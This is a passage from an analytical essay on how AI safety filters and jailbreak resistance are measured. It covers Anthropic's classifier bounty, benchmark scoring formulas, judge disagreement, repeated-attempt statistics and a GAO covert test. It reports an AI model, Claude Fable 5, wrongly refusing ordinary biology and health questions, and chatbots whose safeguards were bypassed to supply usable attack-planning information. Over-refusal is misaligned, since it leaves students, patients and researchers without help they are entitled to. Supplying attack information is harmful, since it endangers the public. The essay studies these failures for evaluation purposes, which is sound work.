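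In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version, nobody found a way to get answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. An easy universal jailbreak is therefore unlikely to have existed, since skilled people with a financial motive would probably have found it. Four attacks on the first-generation system did meet that standard, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates.

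The result does not rule out that a stronger attack could succeed. The paid program also failed to find an attack on the two-stage version that matched an unguarded model on every question, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks in that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable expert result for the production version, so its advantage over the two-stage version could partly reflect who attacked each one.

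The test also did not rule out partial help. The one high-risk attack got detailed answers to at least six questions, which might be enough for someone who already knows the rest. The definition of high-risk excludes attacks that work on five questions or fewer, so the number of high-risk attacks is a poor measure of the risk from people who need only one answer.

### How far the result carries over

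Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the filter, wrote the rules, chose the questions, paid the attackers and designed the judge. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions, but their paper doesn't report these groups' results separately. Anthropic did publish some unfavourable findings, including the 44% refusal rate and the footnote about outside experts, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. An outside tester might still have chosen different questions or a stricter standard for success.

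The narrow subject probably matters more. Few ordinary conversations come close to the production of nerve agents, so a filter can block that subject without troubling many people. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapons instead of chemical weapons alone, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since 0.38 points was an increase over an unfiltered model, but broader rules do seem to cause more wrongful refusals. Later versions made considerably fewer of them.

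Other harms would be harder to describe in rules of this kind. Anthropic can list the steps in making a chemical weapon and allow nearly everything else, but whether a message harms a distressed person, for example, can depend on who is reading it. Neither paper tests the method on such harms, so the 4.4% attack success rate on weapons questions doesn't show how well it would work on them.

### Biology questions and Claude Fable 5

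A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate among people who work on the filtered subject. If 2% of requests concern biology and all wrongful refusals fall on them, a filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests will wrongly refuse 2.5% of those about biology. The rules can also cover most of a science, as they did for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026.

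Fable 5's biology filter is also a classifier trained from a constitution, but its first version blocked almost every biology question. It sent blocked requests to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, so users often got an answer, though not from the model they had chosen. At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than ideal.

Users soon complained about the safeguards. An anonymous biologist wrote in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that they blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and personal health. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), a physician posted a screenshot in which the system appeared to refuse to list the main unanswered questions in cancer research, and other users reported trouble with questions about mitochondria and butterflies.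 Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions sessions that stopped mid-task. Anthropic did not dispute these accounts, but we can't estimate a false-refusal rate from them because people share the most absurd examples.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had chosen the broad filter on purpose. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic instead released the model for other uses and accepted many false refusals in biology for a while. The anonymous biologist disagreed with the premise, arguing that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk without public evidence of competence in biology. Whether the broad filter was justified depends largely on how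 much the model could help, which screenshots of blocked questions can't show.

Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. The revision shows the method's flexibility, since it took several weeks and did not require a new model. But Anthropic did not publish the fallback rate before or after the change. It checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research but gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened protection.

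The update mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic reroutes these researchers' requests as a matter of policy, not through classifier error, because the same laboratory work can help produce a vaccine or a weapon.

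*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and the user was affiliated with a military research institute. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models. The classifiers caught the request, but it was worrying partly because of who the user was, which the text of a request may not reveal.

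Developers have therefore begun to check who is asking. In May 2025, Anthropic let some users bypass its weapons classifiers after manually reviewing their organisation's legitimacy and security. In 2026 it introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for biology, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access program developed with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* states that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. OpenAI limits that program to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, so a student or an independent researcher with the same harmless question would still face the standard filter.

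## A benchmark of refusals: the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Anthropic tested its filter with its own questions and its own judge, so nobody can compare its results with another company's. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores dozens of models on the same tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index gives buyers a first comparison across makers. But its scores include the effect of the makers' filters for proprietary models and not for open-weight ones. The choice of judge could also account for small gaps between models.

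### Five tests and the harms they cover

Four of the five tests are versions of public ones: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model keeps refusing when the user uses common adversarial techniques.

FORTRESS comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Scale AI published 500 of them and kept the others private so that developers can't train on the whole test. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart, which helps identify models that refuse requests because of their subject, whether or not they are harmful. Röttger and colleagues also took this approach in XSTest.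 Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who first asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one and calls it a training exercise.

The index as a whole likewise includes both harmful and harmless requests for each type of harm. It covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that its industry partners were most concerned about. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because the right response depends so much on context. It plans to add such areas later, along with non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious use of software tools.

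This choice makes the results easier to interpret, since few people would defend a model that helps with nerve agents. But the score doesn't measure how a model handles fraud, harassment or political manipulation, which a company running a public chatbot may meet far more often. Legitimate work can also involve the chosen subjects, as users of Claude Fable 5 found. Security testers write attack code as part of their job, and virologists ask about dangerous viruses.

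A refusal rate measures safety least well for self-harm prompts, because a curt refusal can score the same as a kind reply that withholds dangerous detail and suggests a crisis line. The safe-completion method that Yuan and colleagues describe produces partial answers, and if the judge marks these as compliance, the model loses points for behaviour its maker intended.

### One score from two rates

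A test that rewarded only refusals would give its best score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, in a mean that gives refusals more weight. The simplest mean of this kind is:

score = w × R + (1 − w) × C, with w greater than 0.5

R is the share of harmful requests the system refuses, C is the share of harmless requests it answers, and w is the weight on refusals. For illustration, suppose w is two-thirds. A system that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 60 + 26.7, or 86.7.

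The table applies the formula to four invented systems with three different weights.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score, w = 1/2 | Score, w = 2/3 | Score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 70% | 82.5 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Middling | 90% | 80% | 85.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Permissive | 85% | 90% | 87.5 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

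With a weight of two-thirds, the first three systems tie, even though the permissive one answers three times as many harmful requests as the cautious one and the cautious one wrongly refuses three times as many harmless requests. Equal weights put the permissive system first, and a weight of 0.8 puts the cautious one first. The choice of weight depends on a judgment about how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, which testing cannot settle. A company choosing a model for a children's homework app would want a different weight from one choosing a model for a toxicology laboratory, so both should look at the two rates separately.

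The compliance rate probably understates how often models comply with ordinary requests, because the benchmark's harmless requests concern the same kinds of harm as its harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's detector similarly blocked far more harmless prompts when they resembled harmful ones.

### Did the model refuse, or did the filter?

When a maker hosts its own model, the model may refuse a request, or a filter on the maker's servers may block the exchange and return an error or a standard message. Artificial Analysis treats these blocks, called API refusals, separately from refusals by the model. Downstream developers need this distinction because safety tuning comes with the model, but a filter protects only the services that run it.

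The model's share of the overall refusal rate does not show how often the model would refuse without the filter. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a hosted model. An input filter blocks 60, the model refuses 35 of the remaining 40, and 5 get harmful answers. The overall refusal rate is 95%, with 60 points from the filter and 35 from the model. The model refused 87.5% of the requests that reached it, but how it would have responded to the other 60 is unknown. Without the filter, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 35% to 95%.

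An output filter gives clearer evidence. If it blocks a harmful answer that the model has already written, the model failed on that attempt and the filter stopped the answer from reaching the user. But an outside tester who receives only an error message may not know which kind of filter acted. The best way to measure the model's own contribution is to run the same requests with the filter switched off, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, but usually only the maker can do this.

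### Hosted systems against bare models

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models by sending requests to their makers' own endpoints, as paying customers do. It runs open-weight models itself, without any safety classifiers. It chose this setup to simulate how a motivated actor could use each model. Such a person would have to get past any filter the maker runs on a hosted model, but could leave the filter out when running downloaded weights.

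That comparison is a sensible way to measure what attackers face, but a poor way to measure safety tuning. If an open-weight model refuses 88 of 100 harmful requests and a hosted system refuses 95, the open-weight model looks worse. But if its user adds a filter that catches 60% of the 12 harmful answers, about 5 get through, the same number as for the hosted system. The original 7-point gap therefore doesn't show which model had better safety training. It is also a poor guide to the product that a bank or hospital would build with the open-weight model, since a careful company would add a filter and accept some extra false refusals.

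The open-weight score may, however, overstate the protection against a determined attacker. The tests remove the filter but leave the safety tuning in place, and an attacker with the weights could weaken that tuning by further training. The score therefore falls between the protection a well-built product would give and the protection that remains against an attacker who alters the model.

Artificial Analysis also ranks open-weight models separately. Comparisons within that ranking are fairer because all the models run without filters. Comparisons among proprietary models are equally clear, but they measure how often each company's hosted service refuses. The combined ranking needs the most caution.

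### The companies behind the index

The index uses a classification of business risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched a related set of tools, Model Risk Bench, on the same day as the index. The tools combine definitions of risk, tests and further training for open-weight models.

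Artificial Analysis names 24 other supporting organisations. Six of them develop models: AI21, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Reflection. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Gray Swan, HiddenLayer and Straiker sell security products, and AfterQuery, Handshake, Mercor and Scale supply training data. The rest are Alice, Applied Compute, Cohesity, Fleet AI, Goodfire, Hirundo, Hugging Face, MITRE and NetApp. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in which risks the index covers. Hugging Face expects to become part of NVIDIA, which makes the Nemotron open models.

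Scale AI has the most visible double role, since it wrote FORTRESS and also trained Nemotron to be safer in four of the risk areas in NVIDIA and Microsoft's classification. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), some of these risks had no public test, so the company built new ones, measured Nemotron, and then trained it to do better. Each new test has a harmful half and a legitimate half, and the company reports that the models kept their general abilities.

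Developers should find weaknesses in their models and train against them. But when the same company writes the test and trains the model, the improved score is weaker evidence of how the model handles requests unlike those in the test. Private prompts written by someone else would be a better check. Nothing in Scale AI's account suggests that it trained Nemotron on the index's own prompts.

### Eight judges, one set of answers

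Every refusal rate and attack success rate depends on a judge, and researchers often take their judge from earlier work without saying what it counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others adopted one from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

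To measure the effect, the researchers used eight automated judges to score the same set of responses. They collected 2,080 responses by sending 520 harmful requests to two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under each of two attacks. One judge checked for stock refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were the language model GPT-4o with different prompts. The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand, following a written guideline.

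The weaker attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, according to the human labels. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table combines the results for both models and compares four of the judges with the human labels. Its totals follow from the numbers of missed and added successes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Judge | Responses marked as successful attacks | Of these, also marked by the human | Attack success rate |
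|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 48 | 48 | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's overall success rate is closer to the human's than Llama Guard's is, but it found only 13 of the 48 successes that the human marked. The other 45 responses it marked as successes were ones the human considered failures. A judge can therefore produce a plausible rate when the successes it misses and the failures it marks as successes roughly cancel out, and a reader who has only the rate can't detect this.

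The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, a significant difference. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the models.

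Wan and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to particular kinds of response. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation missed many of those too, because it has no category for misinformation. It also scored each response without the request, and it flagged 32 of Llama-3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned the weapons. Flagging these refusals was an error, whereas the misinformation problem is partly a dispute about what counts as harm.

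The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. One judge rated each response from 1 to 5. Using the same ratings, the researchers found a rate of 4.6% when they counted every score of 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only a 5.

Of the judges tested, a GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes or no agreed best with the human labeller. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21. These scores measure agreement with only one person, who acknowledges that someone else might have labelled some responses differently. The experiment also used only English requests from one dataset.

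Large differences were much more stable across judges. Under all eight, the second attack, which alters the model itself, had a higher success rate than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A 50-point gap in a safety ranking is therefore probably real, but a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily disappear or reverse with a different judge. FORTRESS tries to reduce this dependence on the judge by giving each prompt its own scoring criteria and using a panel of language models as judges, an approach that helps most when the models make different mistakes.

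### Ten attempts instead of one

Two researchers with the same model and the same judge can still report very different rates if one of them lets the attacker try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

A 5% rate per attempt and a 40% rate within ten attempts can describe exactly the same system.

Real attempts are not independent. A model might always answer the same 5% of the requests in a test and never answer the others, so repeating the attempts would leave the rate at 5%. An attacker who learns from each failure might succeed more than 40% of the time. Simple conversion therefore can't replace a test with repeated attempts, but it shows how much the number of attempts matters.

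The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company and one of the index's partners, gives the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. The table extends these figures to more attempts, assuming that attempts are independent.

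| Model | One attempt (measured) | Ten attempts (calculated) | 100 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

Gemini's failure rate on a single attempt is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's. After 100 attempts, it would be only about 1.3 times as high, because both models would be close to certain to fail at least once. The lower rate still helps because an attacker needs more time and the provider has more chances to notice, but it would not stop a patient attacker.

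Gray Swan uses a different count for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports those rates as the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of failing on each attack would score 54% on that measure. Comparing the two sets of figures directly might therefore exaggerate how much better models resist requests about weapons than prompt injection, because part of the gap comes from the counting.

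### Universal jailbreaks and relative grades

The research nonprofit FAR.AI instead counts universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, built by combining more than 60 publicly known techniques. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, it had spent more than $14,200 without finding any.

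The number of universal jailbreaks depended heavily on how FAR.AI built the attacks. On Grok, 1,000 random combinations yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks yielded 385. If each attack counts at most once, the success rates are 6.3% and 77% under the same definition of success. A test with a larger share of random attacks would have made Grok look much safer. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact figures, because both methods found more universal jailbreaks on Grok than on Gemini and none on the other two models.

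These numbers can't be converted into one another. FAR.AI's count would exclude an attack that worked on half of the requests in a subject, but the same attack would have a 50% success rate in an ordinary test. A high refusal rate in the Artificial Analysis index doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, because the index uses a limited set of common techniques. A fair ranking requires the same requests, number of attempts, kind of attacker and judge.

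AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades each chatbot against a reference made up of other models. It was also one of the two benchmarks in the OLMo 3 comparison. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which describes version 1.0, explains that a good grade means a system presents no more risk than a reference of accessible models on the hazards tested, so the system may still present some risk.

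Relative grades are easy to understand, but a system's grade can change even when the system doesn't. Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 4% of the test prompts and a chatbot gives them to 2%, so the chatbot compares well. If MLCommons later adopted a better reference with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot would compare badly, although its users would be no worse off. A chatbot can also earn a good grade by beating a weak reference while still producing many harmful answers.

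MLCommons is unusually open about the uncertainty in its grades, which it attributes to the choice of prompts, errors by the judging models, and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. The choice of prompts alone can create substantial uncertainty. If a system gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, its measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3%. AILuminate also uses single, artificial prompts instead of recorded conversations with malicious or vulnerable people, so a chatbot could earn a good grade and still respond badly to someone whose distress emerges over a long conversation.

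## The GAO test: government investigators against four chatbots

Unlike a benchmark, a person who wanted help with an attack would keep trying after a refusal and probably use the finished product, with any filters and account monitoring the company runs. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini this way. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but all four still gave usable information for planning an attack in under 12 hours.

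The test shows that investigators could make these safeguards fail in less than a day, but it can't measure how often they fail.

### One scenario per chatbot

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people, and sabotage of the power grid to damage the economy. It picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It also identified each platform by a random letter, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

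The investigators used the consumer versions available that spring. *A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) lists these as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO withheld its prompts, saying only that it had used common techniques for getting around safeguards.

GAO judged the responses by whether the information could help someone plan and carry out an attack, not by any company's usage policy. It checked this through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the GAO report, said the experts had confirmed that both kinds of attack would work. GAO's own conclusion was a little more cautious. It called the plans "largely viable" and noted that a real attack would also depend on circumstances beyond the information the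 chatbots supplied. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that the plans contained factual errors, and that GAO modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested.

The test's main strength is that it was covert. Anthropic had paid people to attack its filter and so expected the attacks, but none of the four companies knew that GAO was testing its product. The test therefore covered the companies' account monitoring as well as their models and filters, though any response from the monitoring seems to have come too late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Deleting an answer the user has already read doesn't prevent the harmful output, although a suspension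 might disrupt the user's next steps.

### Too few trials to rank the platforms

All four companies sent GAO written responses. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the results were a snapshot of spring 2026, came from too few tests to support statistical conclusions, and were not a basis for ranking the platforms.

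GAO ran one test per platform. Suppose a team like GAO's would succeed against a given platform in a fraction p of such tests. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one test rules out only values of p below 5%. If all four platforms were equally resistant, the chance of four successes would be p⁴, which is 5% when p is about 0.47. Even when pooled this way, the results are consistent with a team that would fail about half the time.

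Even a precise value of p would not be a harmful-response rate. FedScoop reported that GAO submitted more than 300 prompts for one company. A chatbot could refuse most of these and still provide enough in its remaining answers for a workable plan. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer responses, which is compatible with GAO's finding because the refusals slowed the investigators but did not stop them.

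The use of different scenarios also makes the platforms harder to rank. If one platform's safeguards failed sooner than another's, they might have been weaker, or the scenario might have been easier. Random assignment prevents investigators from deliberately giving one company the harder scenario, but with four platforms it can't balance the two groups. A proper comparison would need to test every platform in both scenarios, several times each, with different investigators.

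### Would a search engine have done as well?

Anthropic also questioned whether the test showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

In such a comparison, researchers would randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use a chatbot. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. The difference in the groups' success rates or completion times would show how much the chatbot helped.

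Without a comparison to people using a search engine, GAO's result shows that safeguards failed but not how much the failure matters. A detailed plan for an attack is a harmful output under almost any policy, even if every fact in it is available online. But if people with a search engine could produce an equally good plan in the same time, stronger safeguards would prevent few attacks. I expect chatbots to offer some advantage in gathering and organising scattered information, but the GAO test did not measure how much.

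The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from which source. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

That settles whether the safeguards failed, but who could repeat the result still depends partly on where the details came from. An experienced investigator knows which follow-up questions to ask and may notice when an answer is wrong. GAO warns that AI can fill gaps in the knowledge of less-skilled people, but its test doesn't show what such a person would have obtained. GAO also acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Hassan's claim that a terrorist could get a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours is plausible, but the test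 doesn't demonstrate it.

### OpenAI's replay of 325 responses

By the time GAO released its report on 18 November 2026, the companies had newer models. Google said the tests had involved earlier ones. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, claimed to have improved "every layer" of its technology since the testing. Anthropic described new protections and asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results.

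OpenAI went further and sent the requests behind 325 of the responses under review to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. This was OpenAI's own assessment, which GAO did not independently verify in its report.

The replay is reasonable evidence that the same requests would now work less well, but much weaker evidence that the same investigators would fail. They chose their prompts in response to the older model's answers, and they would have changed them after each refusal from Astra. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed how large the difference between fixed and adaptive prompts can be. A better test would give a new team the same scenarios, the same 12 hours and the current product.

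### Hours to failure

The UK AI Security Institute has measured effort more systematically, by recording how long its experts need to defeat successive systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

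Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave more exact figures in a talk. According to the summary of Davies (2025) in *State of Jailbreaks*, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42. The institute's later work suggests that its team can still jailbreak the strongest systems within a working day. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

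| Test | What counted as success | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, earlier model | Universal jailbreak | 10 minutes |
| AI Security Institute, model released six months later | Universal jailbreak | 7 hours |
| AI Security Institute, newest ChatGPT in spring 2026 | Hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| GAO, four chatbots in spring 2026 | Usable information for one attack scenario | Under 12 hours each |

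The rows aren't directly comparable. A universal jailbreak has to work across many requests, while GAO needed only one plan per platform. The institute's experts do this work for a living and can use software that sends thousands of automated prompts, so they may make far more attempts per hour than GAO did.

The subject of the request also matters. Davies's summary gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put much of their effort into blocking requests about biological and chemical weapons, as Anthropic did with its filter. GAO's two scenarios involve neither, so GAO may have tested the chatbots where their protection was weaker.

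Time to failure also varies by luck. In the simplest model, an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, and the chance of succeeding within t hours is:

P(success within t hours) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Here m is the mean time such an attacker needs. With a mean of 7 hours, an attacker would succeed within 12 hours about 82% of the time. But a single measured time is weak evidence about the mean. If one attack took 6 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from 1.6 to 237 hours.

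The improvement is probably real despite this uncertainty, but the true factor could be much smaller or larger than 40. If each of the institute's two times came from a single attack, and the two models were equally resistant, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer model would occur about 2.4% of the time. The two models may also be an unusually favourable pair.

Real attackers learn as they go, so their chance of success is not constant, and the time they need falls sharply once somebody has succeeded. A universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find might take a few minutes to reuse. A longer time to failure is most valuable when it gives the company time to notice the attacker or fix the weakness before the method spreads.

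A more capable model isn't automatically harder to misuse. In Davies's figures, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and according to the summary, the gains in safety came from engineering investment. The companies say newer models have replaced the ones GAO tested, but their claims of improvement depend on what each company changed in its safeguards.

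### What red-teamers are told to look for

GAO's investigators worked from two specific scenarios, and different instructions might have led them to different failures. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the choice of instructions matters. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some lacked any explanation of what would count as harmful.

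They then ran an experiment with language models as the attackers. They took instructions from five real exercises, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The least detailed version named only a broad area, such as physical harm, and the most detailed named one harm within it. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and used them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

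The table shows the attack success rates for the three kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Broad area | Narrower area | One particular harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the attack success rate for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but the most detailed ones raised it for psychological harm. The rate for physical harm fell more sharply on GLM-5.2, the largest target model, from 13.9% with the broad instructions to about 5% with either of the narrower ones, apparently because naming a severe harm triggered more refusals.

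Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%), and less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones.

To compare these influences, Feffer and colleagues fitted a model of this form, where P is the chance that an attack succeeds:

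log(P / (1 − P)) = effects of detail, length, examples and definitions + u_harm + u_template + u_target

The u terms are shifts for each kind of harm, each original set of instructions and each target model. A typical shift for the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the target model. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm attackers were told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked, though these estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models.

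The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for detail, because Feffer and colleagues varied only the level of detail themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The study also relied on a single judge. The researchers found the same patterns when they used a proprietary model as an attacker and as a target, which is some evidence that the patterns don't depend on one attacking model.

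The attackers were not people, so these percentages can't be used to correct GAO's result. Human investigators may follow instructions more loosely, or depart from them when they find something interesting. But a team that looks only for help with bombings and grid attacks, human or not, learns nothing about how the same chatbots handle fraud or a suicidal user.

Feffer and colleagues argue that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce it. When publishing the exact text would be dangerous, they suggest describing its features, such as length, level of detail and whether it defines harm. For a test like GAO's, this would let other investigators run a comparable test without giving attackers the prompts.

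## Filters supplied to other developers

GAO tested chatbots whose makers had chosen all the safeguards. Many people use the same models inside another company's product, such as a shop's help desk or a homework app. The product's developer has considerable control over whether a content filter runs and how strict it is.

Developers can get a filter in three main ways. A moderation service, such as OpenAI's, checks text only when the developer submits it. Some cloud platforms, such as Microsoft's, apply filters by default. A developer can also download a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and run it alongside the main model. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard series and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text under a policy that the developer writes.

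In independent tests from 2025 and 2026, the OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta filters missed between a third and almost nine-tenths of the harmful material. Much of it fell outside the categories they cover.

| | OpenAI's moderation service | Microsoft's default filter | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | 13 categories of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence | Hazards on a list that Meta chose |
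| If the developer does nothing | No filtering | Blocks medium and high severity | No filtering |
| Who sets the threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who can switch it off | Developer | Developer, with Microsoft's approval | Developer |

### Who decides what to block

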